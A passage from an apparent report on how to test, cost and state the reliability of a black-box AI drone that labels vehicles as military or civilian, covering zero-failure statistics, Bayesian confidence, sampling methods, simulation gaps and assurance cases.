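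The argument still has considerable merit. Porter and colleagues also held that valid generalisation is impossible without a model, and random sampling only partly avoids this problem, because it replaces a model of the machine with a model of the conditions of use. This works well for a camera at the gate of a base, where a year of footage shows what turns up and how often, but poorly where the enemy decides what turns up.

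An average also doesn't show in which conditions the system does better or worse. An official deciding whether a thousand drones will make fewer mistakes over a year than human observers needs the average. A platoon commander about to send one drone over burnt farmland needs to know how it performs there, and if no trial took place over burnt farmland, the sample gives almost no information about that. Testers can fill such a gap with another 299 trials, but only once somebody has identified the condition. The honest assessment that Porter and colleagues mentioned can therefore include a number for the average risk, but the risk in a particular untested condition, or for a profile that an enemy has changed, remains unknown in the way they feared.

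### Where testing runs out

Even with a perfect sample, testing can demonstrate only so low a failure rate. Three papers established this for systems whose failures can kill people, and their figures are easy to check.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a program that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

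One failure is too little evidence to judge a program by. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would have to wait for three failures to keep the risk of rejecting a good program at 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse at about 1%. With 10,000 copies under test, that would take 342 years. The zero-failure rule requires almost the same total testing time, since 95% confidence calls for about three average lifetimes without a failure.

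Debugging does not overcome the limit. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment in which engineers removed bugs from a program one by one. The trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They found one favourable case, a system that makes few decisions in service but can make them quickly under test. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They did not expect this to help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and they noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A drone that labels a few dozen vehicles a day is closer to the favourable case, as long as somebody knows the correct labels.

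Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit. They calculate that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, a drone that has completed 300 trials without a mistake has roughly even odds of making one in the next 300.

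During tests of a command and control system, engineers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and after 130 it was 1,054. Testing had to increase almost twelvefold to raise that estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest may hardly ever appear.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to American roads, where human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, assuming it was about the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400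 years with the same fleet.

Testing for injuries takes far less driving. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a little under 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, and the same fleet could drive them in about 65 days. Whether testing is feasible depends on the failure rate that testers want to rule out.

Testing can feasibly support many military claims. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk from complex equipment in return for protection against the enemy. A few hundred trials can support a claim that no more than 1% of labels are wrong. But supporting a limit of one in a million on strikes against civilians would take about three million trials without such a strike, more than any test range could supply.

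### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian inference lets testers include what they knew before the trials, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. They express their initial belief about the failure probability as a set of weights on its possible values, called a prior, then use the trial results to adjust the weights. But a full prior covers every possible failure probability, and nobody has evidence that detailed. Two priors that seem equally reasonable can therefore lead to quite different conclusions.

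In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior belief that the evidence justifies, for example "I am 90% confident that the drone mislabels no more than 0.1% of vehicles". Many priors fit that statement, so the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the trials.

For a clean set of n trials, a formula from Salako and Muhammad gives this lowest confidence. Let a be the assessor's initial belief that the failure probability is no higher than a target q, and let p be the ceiling that the assessor wants to claim. The confidence is then at least

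a(1 − q)ⁿ / [a(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula pessimistically assumes that a drone that meets the target only just meets it, and that a drone worse than the ceiling is only slightly worse. These assumptions make a clean record as unlikely as it can be for a good drone and as likely as it can be for a bad one. The trials therefore distinguish good drones from bad ones as weakly as the assessor's statement allows.

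Suppose the drone's target failure rate is 0.1% and the ceiling is 1%. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the drone meets the target needs 83 trials without a failure to become 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than the ceiling. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 326, and would be 93.8% confident after the drone's 300 failure-free trials. The second assessor needs more than the 299 trials required by the zero-failure rule because the claim is stronger. It concerns the probability that this drone is good enough, not how often a method succeeds over many systems.

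At the other extreme, an assessor who starts with 95% belief needs no trials. A programme office under pressure could therefore avoid a test campaign by raising the starting belief, so reviewers should check that figure first.

Salako and Muhammad list evidence that could justify the initial belief, such as independent verification results, the rigour of the development process, robustness checks, and experience with comparable systems. Formal interview methods can turn experts' views of this evidence into probabilities. The evidence has to come from before the trials, because a trial result that has already raised the initial belief cannot be counted again.

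Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its reliability target on all n of its past projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Being 90% confident of the next success would therefore take eight successes in eight projects. The new product must also be similar to the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Evidence of this sort is especially scarce for a black box, because a vendor that hides its design from testers also hides much of what might have persuaded them that the design was sound.

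Researchers have applied the method to self-driving cars for several years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) presents it as a way to take account of evidence from outside the road tests, but warns that to show extreme reliability, this evidence would have to support very strong initial beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the mathematics and argues that operational testing matters more for machine learning, which rules out most established ways to gain assurance.

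The 2026 work by Salako and Muhammad covers software that, like the drone's, gives one of two answers, and it shows how sharply a single failure can lower confidence. To handle failures, the assessor must also state a floor, a failure probability that no such system could go below. Suppose the floor for the drone is 0.01%, and an assessor who started at 90% confidence has reached 95% after 83 trials without a failure. If the drone mislabels the next vehicle, the guaranteed confidence falls to about 17%. Getting back to 95% would take another 455 trials without a failure.

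Even that may be too optimistic, because the calculation ignores which mistake the drone made. Suppose it labelled a civilian vehicle military. An assessor who has set a floor only for mistakes in total must allow for the possibility that a good drone never makes this particular mistake. If so, one such mistake shows that the drone is not good, so confidence drops to zero and no number of clean trials can restore it. If the assessor has evidence for a separate floor for each kind of mistake, confidence can recover, though perhaps very slowly. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, recovery took about a thousand times more clean results than it seemed to need when the log did not record the kind of mistake.

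If the assessor has any doubt that the trials are independent, trials without failures at first raise the guaranteed confidence as usual, but after a certain number the confidence begins to fall and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a long run without failures can also come from a poor system in easy conditions that happen to last. A drone that has labelled thousands of vehicles correctly through one dry summer may be very good, or it may not have met the weather in which it fails.

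## What does more assurance cost, and how can a budget buy more of it?

Suppose each live trial of the drone costs $20,000, an invented figure meant to cover range time, crew, target vehicles and analysis. The zero-failure rule then gives a price for each ceiling on the failure probability, at 95% confidence:

| Ceiling | Clean trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | 299 | $6.0 million |
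| 0.1% | 2,995 | $59.9 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $599.1 million |

Each step in lowering the ceiling on the error rate costs far more and rules out fewer mistakes. Lowering it from 5% to 1% costs an extra $4.8 million and rules out up to 40 mistakes per thousand labels. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% costs an extra $54 million and rules out at most nine more. After 300 clean trials, the next $20,000 lowers the ceiling by about 0.003 of a percentage point.

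These prices are for plans that allow no mistakes, and a drone is likely to pass such a plan only if its error rate is far below the ceiling. A drone that mislabels 0.5% of vehicles meets a 1% ceiling but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. Even a drone that mislabels 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake. A plan that allows one mistake needs 473 trials and costs $9.5 million.

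By the same arithmetic, a 1% ceiling on each of the ten kinds of terrain costs $6 million with a decision model and $59.8 million without one. A programme office negotiating for access to the vendor's design could compare the vendor's price with that difference of about $54 million. If the office retrains the drone every month and cannot show that earlier test results still apply, a single 1% ceiling costs about $72 million a year.

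### Estimating the price of a real campaign

Deonandan, Lane and colleagues report in *Cost and Risk Considerations for Test and Evaluation* that actual data on what testing costs, and what drives the cost, are difficult to obtain. Planners usually base a test budget on similar past projects and adjust it for the new system. This works poorly for groups of unmanned vehicles that operate together, because few such projects exist. The paper also reports that field tests cost considerably more than simulated ones, and that access becomes far more expensive in space and under water.

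They set out to build a parametric cost model, which is a set of formulas that estimate cost from features of a project. *A Cost Model for Testing Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems* (Deonandan, 2011), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, develops the model further. The model uses eight measures of the size of the job, including the numbers of requirements, mission scenarios, interfaces and tests. Another 20 factors raise or lower the cost of a job of a given size, such as the system's level of autonomy, the team's experience and the tightness of the schedule. The model is meant to estimate the probability that a test programme will finish within a given budget.

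Deonandan and colleagues cite a ratio of about five data points for each variable, so fitting such a model with 28 variables to past data would take about 140 completed test programmes. They used experts' ratings instead and planned to update them as project data came in. The experts rated time constraints, integration, complexity, and understanding of the architecture and requirements as the most important influences on cost.

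For the drone, such a model could replace the invented $20,000 with an estimate based on the actual range, crew and schedule. The office could not use it to decide how many trials to run, because the number of trials is one of the model's inputs. The office has to choose a ceiling first, work out the number of trials from it, and then estimate their cost.

### Stopping early

Testers can stop early if they write the stopping rule before the first trial and allow for it in the calculation, but they may not simply stop when the results look good. The simplest rule is to abandon a zero-failure campaign at the first mistake, since the campaign can no longer succeed. A drone that mislabels 5% of vehicles makes its first mistake after about 20 trials on average, so the testers would typically spend about $400,000, rather than $6 million, before rejecting it.

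A sequential probability ratio test can also shorten the testing of good drones. After every trial, the testers divide the probability of getting the results so far from a bad drone by the probability of getting them from a good one. Suppose "good" means a failure probability of 0.1%, "bad" means 1%, and the testers allow a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict. The ratio starts at 1. Each correct label multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each mistake multiplies it by 10. The testers stop and accept the drone if the ratio falls to 1/19, or stop and reject it if the ratio reaches 19.

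They accept the drone after 326 correct labels without a mistake, or after 580 with one mistake. They reject it if a second mistake comes within the first 185 trials. A fixed-length plan with similar risks needs 628 trials, allows two mistakes and costs $12.6 million. Under the sequential rule, a good drone has a 72% chance of acceptance after 326 trials, for $6.5 million. But the office cannot know the final bill beforehand, and a drone that is neither good nor bad by these definitions can take a long time to judge.

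### Choosing where to test

Random sampling wastes trials if testers already have some idea where the drone makes mistakes. They can instead use stratified sampling, in which they fix the number of trials in each condition, then weight each condition's results by its share of the operational profile. Suppose snow makes up 10% of the profile, and the drone mislabels 9% of vehicles in snow and 0.1% elsewhere, so its average failure probability is 0.99%. If testers run half their trials in snow, 300 trials estimate that average about as precisely as 900 random ones, which saves $12 million.

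The best split depends on failure rates that the testers do not yet know, so they usually need a small first batch of trials to estimate them. If they guess badly, the same number of trials can support a weaker claim. Suppose they split 300 trials evenly between snow and everything else, and the drone makes no mistakes. The ceiling on its average failure probability is then about 1.8%, because only 150 trials cover the other 90% of the profile. Splitting the trials in proportion to the profile lowers that ceiling to 1%, but leaves only 30 trials in snow, which support a ceiling there of 9.5%. The office therefore has to decide before testing whether it most needs a claim about the average or one about snow.

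Importance sampling makes rare situations more common in the tests than in the profile, then corrects for this by weighting each result by the situation's probability in the profile divided by its probability in the tests. Suppose that 0.5% of vehicles in the profile are under a certain kind of netting, and that the drone mislabels a fifth of those but no others. Its failure probability is 0.1%, and 300 trials drawn at random from the profile have a 74% chance of showing no mistakes. If the testers instead put netting over half the vehicles, they can expect about 30 mistakes in 300 trials. Each netted vehicle has a weight of 0.5/50, or 0.01, so 30 mistakes count as 0.3. Dividing by 300 gives the correct rate of 0.1%.

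This method measures only the weaknesses that testers know how to provoke. The other 150 vehicles, which had no netting, were all labelled correctly, but that is only enough evidence to claim an error rate below about 2% for such vehicles. A weakness nobody suspects could therefore cause 20 times as many mistakes as the netting does. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that roboticists mainly use simulators to decide which situations to oversample. For this, the simulator has to be accurate enough to show where the real robot will fail.

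Testers can also let a program choose each trial. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a statistical model predicts a robot's performance from camera viewpoint, table height and object position, and a selection rule uses the predictions to pick the next real trial. The experiments compare six combinations of model and rule under a budget of 100 trials. Such a model can save trials only if results in one condition help predict results in nearby ones, which testers of a black box have to check. In related work, researchers also try to limit how much testers have to change between trials, because each change takes time. The drone's testers could photograph many vehicles on one sortie, but the results would share the same light and haze, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of results from separate sorties.

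### Searching for failures

Search programs look for any failure, or for the conditions in which success turns into failure, rather than sampling the operational profile. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The algorithm is rewarded for making the system fail, and rewarded more if the disturbances are plausible. Over many runs it learns to produce likely failures.

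Boundary search concentrates test runs on conditions where a small change has a large effect on the result. Suppose the drone labels a truck correctly from 2 kilometres and wrongly from 4, and the label changes only once in between. A program can try 3 kilometres, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight runs locate the change to within 8 metres, which would take about 250 evenly spaced runs. Real search programs vary many factors at once, so the boundary is a surface and may have several separate parts.

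The Department of Defense refers testers to the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a program for testing unmanned vehicles, and to two similar programs. It recommends using the kind of search these programs run to choose conditions for live trials. It says such searches can explore the operational space effectively even when nobody fully understands the AI, but only if the simulations are sufficiently representative.

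A search that finds no failures does not by itself give an upper bound on the failure probability, because the zero-failure rule applies only to randomly drawn trials. To get a bound from a search, testers would need to know how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. They can get some evidence of this by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds, but they learn little from this about faults of other kinds. Testers also cannot infer the failure rate from the number of failures found, because a search might find 500 failures that all require a combination of fog, low sun and netting that occurs once in ten years.

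Search still lets a test budget buy more assurance. A drone that mislabels 1% of vehicles has a 95% chance of spoiling a 299-trial campaign with at least one error, so it is worth looking for its weaknesses in a simulator first. Deonandan and colleagues say that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times more than during requirements and design. Search can also find situations such as the netting, and testers can then use importance sampling in live trials to estimate how much each one adds to the failure rate.

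### What a million simulated runs can prove

A million live trials would cost $20 billion at the drone's price. A programme that could never afford them may easily afford a million simulated trials. If the simulated vehicles follow the operational profile and the drone labels every one correctly, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the drone's failure probability in the simulator is at most 0.0003%.

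For the real drone, testers also have to allow for the gap between the simulator and the world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, describes two ways this gap can mislead them. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures and so gives false confidence. A simulator can also give false alarms, and engineers then spend time on failures that would never happen on a road.

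*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines the gap as the difference between the rates measured in simulation and in reality. The real failure probability is therefore at most the simulated one plus the gap, and testers need live trials to bound the gap. Suppose they test the drone on 300 randomly drawn vehicles, both live and in the simulator, and it makes no mistakes in either. They can then be 95% confident that the drone gets at most about 1% of vehicles right in the simulator but wrong in reality. Adding the simulator's 0.0003% leaves the upper limit on the real failure probability at about 1%.

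Strictly, the total is slightly worse than that, because the bound on the simulator and the bound on the gap can each be wrong. To keep 95% confidence overall, testers have to divide the 5% chance of error between the two. If they allow 4.5% for the live trials and 0.5% for the simulated ones, the overall ceiling is 1.03%. The 300 live trials alone support a ceiling of 0.99%, so adding a million failure-free simulated runs has not improved the claim.

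Simulation can also be slow. The Department of Defense points out that some autonomy software works properly only in real time, so testers cannot run the simulation faster without losing realism. At one minute per run, a million runs would take one simulator almost two years.

### Validating the simulator without knowing what matters

Before relying on a simulator, testers have to show that it is realistic enough for the purpose. No simulator reproduces everything, so they check the factors that matter to the system under test. Porter and colleagues describe how this becomes circular for a black box, because testers want the simulator to learn which factors drive the system's decisions but can't validate it until they know those factors.

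Live trials could reveal the factors, but Porter and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive, and someone would first have to certify the system as safe to test on the range. They report that some teams avoid choosing factors by copying a whole test range with laser scanning, so that the simulator contains every feature of the real place. This takes a lot of effort, the simulation may run slower than real time, and the copy represents only one place, so a copy of a desert range contains no snow.

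The Department of Defense acknowledges many of these difficulties and calls simulation a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it. Its claim that simulation offers a way "to address all operational conditions and edge cases" is too strong, because a simulator can contain only the conditions its builders know about.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds a related gap, between a simple mathematical model of a system and the average behaviour of a high-fidelity simulator. The bound holds across all the system's states with a stated probability. Testers would still have to bound the gap between that simulator and the world. The paper's bound also depends on how sharply the system's behaviour can vary between states. Physics can often limit this variation for a vehicle's motion, but testers have no such limit for a black box's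 decisions.

Random live trials avoid part of the circular problem. If testers run the same randomly drawn situations live and in the simulator, they can measure how often the results differ without knowing why. As with random tests of the drone itself, this gives an average over the profile but doesn't explain the differences, and testers pay full price for every live trial.

### Combining simulated and live results

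Several recent methods use such pairs to correct a simulator's results. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) draw many set-ups for a robot arm at random and build a simulated copy of each. They run every copy in the simulator, but run only a small random selection of the set-ups live. The simulated results give a first estimate, which they correct using the average difference between live and simulated results for the set-ups run both ways.

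Suppose a robot succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated runs. In another 100 set-ups it succeeds 70 times live and 76 times in simulation. The simulated success rate is therefore about six percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 72%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. For a robot that succeeds 70% of the time, the variance of a single live result is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If simulation and reality disagree on 10% of the pairs, equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference is 0.10. Testers then need about half as many live trials for the same precision, provided they have plenty of simulated runs. The benefit disappears when disagreement reaches 21%.

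Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer live trials in their experiments. They tested one control program trained for a single task and a more general one adapted to several tasks, varying the objects and starting positions. They also report a case in which the gap was too large for simulation to help. For such cases they offer a cautious version of the method that also uses the estimate from live trials alone.

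The saving probably would not carry over to the drone. If it did, it would be worth $1.2–1.5 million on a 300-trial campaign, minus the cost of building the simulated copies. For a drone that mislabels 1% of vehicles, the variance of a live result is only 0.0099, so a simulator that disagrees with reality on even 1% of vehicles gives no benefit. The method suits robots that fail often, so it is a poor fit for the most expensive military claims, which concern systems that hardly ever fail.

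Building the copies also takes a lot of work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for robots that handle objects, and makes its copies with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. A table with a few objects on it is much easier to copy than a valley full of vehicles.

Mahboob and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful if it helps predict real results. Before each live trial, their method uses simulated data to predict whether the robot will score above or below its average so far. The more confident the prediction, the more weight the live result gets in the final average. If the simulator offers no useful prediction, testers can skip the trial. They prove that the weighted average has a smaller expected error than the plain average only when the weights reduce random variation by more than they distort the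 result. The method could make estimates cheaper, but it does not by itself put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Testers can also mix real and virtual elements in a single trial. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares hundreds of driving tests with the same road layouts and obstacles in four settings: pure simulation, a physical vehicle linked to a simulator, mixed reality, and the real world. Only mixed reality reproduced the real-world failures, and it did better than the other two substitutes on every measure. Testers of the drone could similarly fly the real aircraft and insert virtual vehicles into its camera picture. One sortie could then include many kinds of camouflage that the range does not have, but testers would still need live trials to check that the drone responds to virtual netting as it does to real netting.

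### When another trial is worth its price

Deonandan and colleagues observe that, at some point, further testing no longer reduces risk at a justifiable rate. To find that point, testers need to know what the result will be used for. The Department of Defense suggests putting a value on each decision that could follow a test, using simulation to predict how much each set of live trials would improve knowledge of the system, and weighing that improvement against the cost.

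In a simplified version of the drone example, officials believe there is an 80% chance that the drone is good and mislabels 0.1% of vehicles, and a 20% chance that it is bad and mislabels 2%. Fielding a good drone is worth $50 million, and fielding a bad one does $100 million of damage. If they field it untested, the expected loss from a bad drone is 20% of $100 million, or $20 million. Even a perfect test could only prevent this loss, so no test campaign can be worth more than $20 million. The $60 million campaign for a 0.1% ceiling would therefore cost at least three times what it is worth.

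Each clean trial makes it less likely that the drone is bad:

| Clean trials so far | Chance that the drone is bad | Most that further testing can save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $20 million |
| 100 | 3.5% | $3.5 million |
| 200 | 0.5% | $0.5 million |
| 300 | 0.08% | $0.08 million |

Each further hundred trials costs $2 million. After 200 clean trials, another hundred cannot be worth that much. After 100 clean trials, another hundred is worth about $1.9 million, allowing for the chance that the extra trials miss a bad drone or lead officials to reject a good one. That is less than they cost, so the office should stop at about 100.

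If a bad drone would do $1 billion of damage, ten times as much, the same calculation justifies about 300 trials, only three times as many. Lower failure rates increase the number of trials needed by more. If a good drone mislabelled 0.01% of vehicles and a bad one 0.2%, the testers would need ten times as many trials to tell them apart equally well.

The answer is only as good as the beliefs and values that go into it. Officials may disagree by a factor of ten about the damage from a mistaken strike, and an office that wants to finish early can claim to be more confident in the drone than it is. The calculation also considers only two failure rates, although the drone's actual rate could be between or beyond them. Even so, the calculation makes officials state their assumptions, so a reviewer can change a figure and see whether the decision changes.

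It also shows that a trial has no value for a decision if no possible result would change that decision. The Predator drone failed its operational test, but officials overrode the testers' recommendations and it became a great success in combat. Deonandan and colleagues blame a test process that could not distinguish levels of effectiveness, and they do not advise overriding test results as a habit. If officials intend to field a system whatever the result, another trial can still be worth paying for, but only if the troops learn from it where the system works and where it fails.

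## How should the achieved level be stated?

Suppose the drone labels all 300 vehicles correctly. A contractor could describe the campaign as "tested across all conditions, 100% success", and this would be true if "all conditions" meant the ten kinds of terrain in the test plan. But an official still wouldn't know how often to expect a mistake, because the success rate would also be 100% after 20 trials without a failure, which support a ceiling of 14% on the failure probability, or after 3,000, which support a ceiling of 0.1%.

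A usable statement about the same 300 trials, with invented details, could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property claimed | The drone correctly labels vehicles as military or civilian. A wrong label of either kind counts as a failure. |
| Conditions covered | Daylight, ten kinds of terrain, distances of 1 to 3 km, and vehicles in the proportions of the operational profile dated 1 March. |
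| Bound and confidence level | At most 1% of labels are wrong, averaged over the profile, with 95% confidence. For any single terrain, the ceiling is 9.5%. |
| Assumptions | The profile matches the area of use. No trial affected another. Scorers knew what every vehicle was. |
| Not tested | Smoke, jamming, deliberate deception, and vehicles under netting, which make up 0.5% of the profile but did not come up in the draw. |
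| Trials and money spent | 300 live trials in one campaign, with no discarded runs, for $6.0 million. |
| Next step up | A 0.1% ceiling on the average needs 2,695 more clean trials ($53.9 million). A 1% ceiling in snow needs 269 more clean trials there ($5.4 million). |
| Void if | Anyone changes the software, camera or processor, or the mix of vehicles, terrain or enemy tactics moves away from the profile. |

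The contractor's "success" could mean that the drone returned, that it took a clear picture or that it labelled the vehicle correctly. Naming the property tested removes this ambiguity. It also makes clear that the 1% ceiling covers two mistakes with very different consequences: labelling a civilian vehicle as military and labelling a military vehicle as civilian. A commander worried about strikes on civilians needs a ceiling on the share of civilian vehicles that the drone labels military. If half of the 300 vehicles were civilian, the trials support a ceiling of 2% on that share, rather than 1%.

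Stating the conditions makes it harder to reuse the result under different ones. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because its software, reused from Ariane 4, met launch conditions it was not designed for. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, uses this case to show that engineers can be wrong about which inputs a program will receive. The phrase "all conditions" invites the same error, because each reader will fill in the conditions they have in mind. The row on what was not tested corrects this. In the example, a commander can see from that row that the trials support no claim about vehicles under netting.

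The number of discarded runs matters because a team can make a poor drone look good by reporting only its one clean campaign. Officials who know the price of the next step can compare more assurance with other uses of the money. The price should come with a warning that a drone that mislabels exactly 0.1% of vehicles would get through the extra 2,695 trials without a mistake only about 7% of the time.

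Contractors have most reason to leave out the last row. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, advises re-testing after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Even a change of processor can alter the algorithm's outputs, because the computer on board often stores numbers less precisely than the one used for training. The statement should therefore identify the exact version of everything the testers flew.

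### How readers take words and numbers

A summary for senior officials may shrink the table to a phrase such as "low risk of error", which readers can interpret differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of national estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that officials interpreted the assessment "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and that the confusion contributed to the invasion's failure.

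Defining the words helps only partly. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked people in 24 countries how they understood terms climate scientists use, such as "very likely". The scientists publish a numerical definition of each term, but readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than defined. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word.

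Officials sometimes object that a precise number will make decision-makers overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those given verbal ones. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. These findings are a reason to give officials numbers calculated from trials, and to be warier of numbers based on expert judgement.

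Calculated numbers can still mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious doubts about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers relied instead on numerical estimates that took too little account of uncertainty. Confidence levels are also easy to misunderstand. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 psychology researchers and 442 students six false statements about what a 95% confidence interval means. Both groups accepted more than three on average.

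Testers can reduce these misreadings by adding two sentences to the table. One explains the confidence level: "the method used to calculate this ceiling gives a ceiling that holds at least 95 times in 100". The other turns the ceiling into events a commander can picture. For example, at an error rate of 1%, 100 drones that each label 40 vehicles a day make about 40 mistakes a day. Dstl points out that exposure to a risk grows with the number of systems and the time they spend in use, so an error rate that is tolerable for one drone on trial may not be for a fleet.

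### Combining the trials with other evidence

The 1% ceiling holds only if the assumptions in the table are true, and the 300 trials cannot show that they are. Evidence that the profile matches the area of use has to come from surveillance footage or intelligence reports, and evidence that the fielded drones are identical to the tested ones comes from factory records. An assurance case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". A report from the research institute SRI similarly notes that conventional standards essentially list the evidence developers must produce. An assurance case also explains why that evidence supports the claim.

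*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method devised by Bloomfield and Rushby, is one of several proposed ways to build such a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists its parts. Claims state properties of the system, evidence establishes facts that bear on those claims, and arguments connect the two. Side claims state what must be true for an argument to work. Defeaters are doubts or objections that would undermine a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

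For the drone, the top claim might be that its labels are good enough for deciding where to send a patrol, in one named valley, until the end of autumn. The argument runs through three smaller claims:

- The drone mislabels at most 1% of vehicles drawn from the profile. The evidence is the 300 clean trials.
- The profile matches the valley. The evidence is a year of footage.
- The drones in the valley are the same as the tested ones. The evidence is the configuration records.

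A side claim is that a 1% error rate is tolerable for this purpose, because a patrol looks for itself before it acts.

The team then writes down every doubt it can think of. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says the team may respond to a doubt by adding new claims to the case, addressing it directly with new evidence, or judging that it does not apply. If someone suspects that the scorers missed some mistakes, the testers can answer with a log of where they parked each vehicle. A doubt about whether the drone confuses boats with lorries does not apply, because the valley has no navigable water. But if someone points out that no trial included netting, the team has no evidence to answer with. It must pay for more trials, narrow the top claim to vehicles without netting, or leave the doubt in the case for the official to see.

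Some doubts are about conditions after the system is fielded, such as whether the enemy will start using netting in response to the drone. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to civilian AI models, calls these contextual doubts and suggests monitoring the case while the system is in use. Armed forces usually require separate cases for safety, security and reliability, but Tate wants a single case for each system. Netting illustrates why, because it is a problem for all three. Tate asserts, without proof, that separate cases will be harder to make and less efficient.

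In 2021 the University of York published a more specific method for machine learning, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages: defining the scope of the case, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. Each stage comes with an argument template and a list of the evidence to put into it. At the data stage, for example, the drone's developers would have to argue that their training pictures were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

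When the vendor withholds the design, government testers can carry out only some of these stages. They can set the scope and requirements, verify the drone by testing it, and check how it works with the rest of the system, but the vendor holds the evidence about data and training. Other evidence may make up for part of the gap. *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020), a Dstl-sponsored thesis, presents a tool for choosing among kinds of software evidence by strength, cost and time. It applies the tool to defence case studies and concludes that a varied set of evidence can match the level of compliance that full evidence about the development process would give. This is encouraging for programmes with uncooperative suppliers, but it is easier to find a substitute for a missing design document than for the reasons behind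 a neural network's outputs.

Like Porter and colleagues, Tate considers those reasons close to indispensable, because they carry over to situations that nobody has tested. Assurance 2.0 also calls for an indefeasible argument, which means that no credible new information would change the verdict. A black box can hardly meet that standard. The verdict on the self-driving car that passed every trial on roads with raised edges would change if testers learned that it detects rises in the ground. Testers of such a system can make an indefeasible case only for a much narrower claim, such as one about its average error rate on roads like those in the trials.

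### Objections to assurance cases

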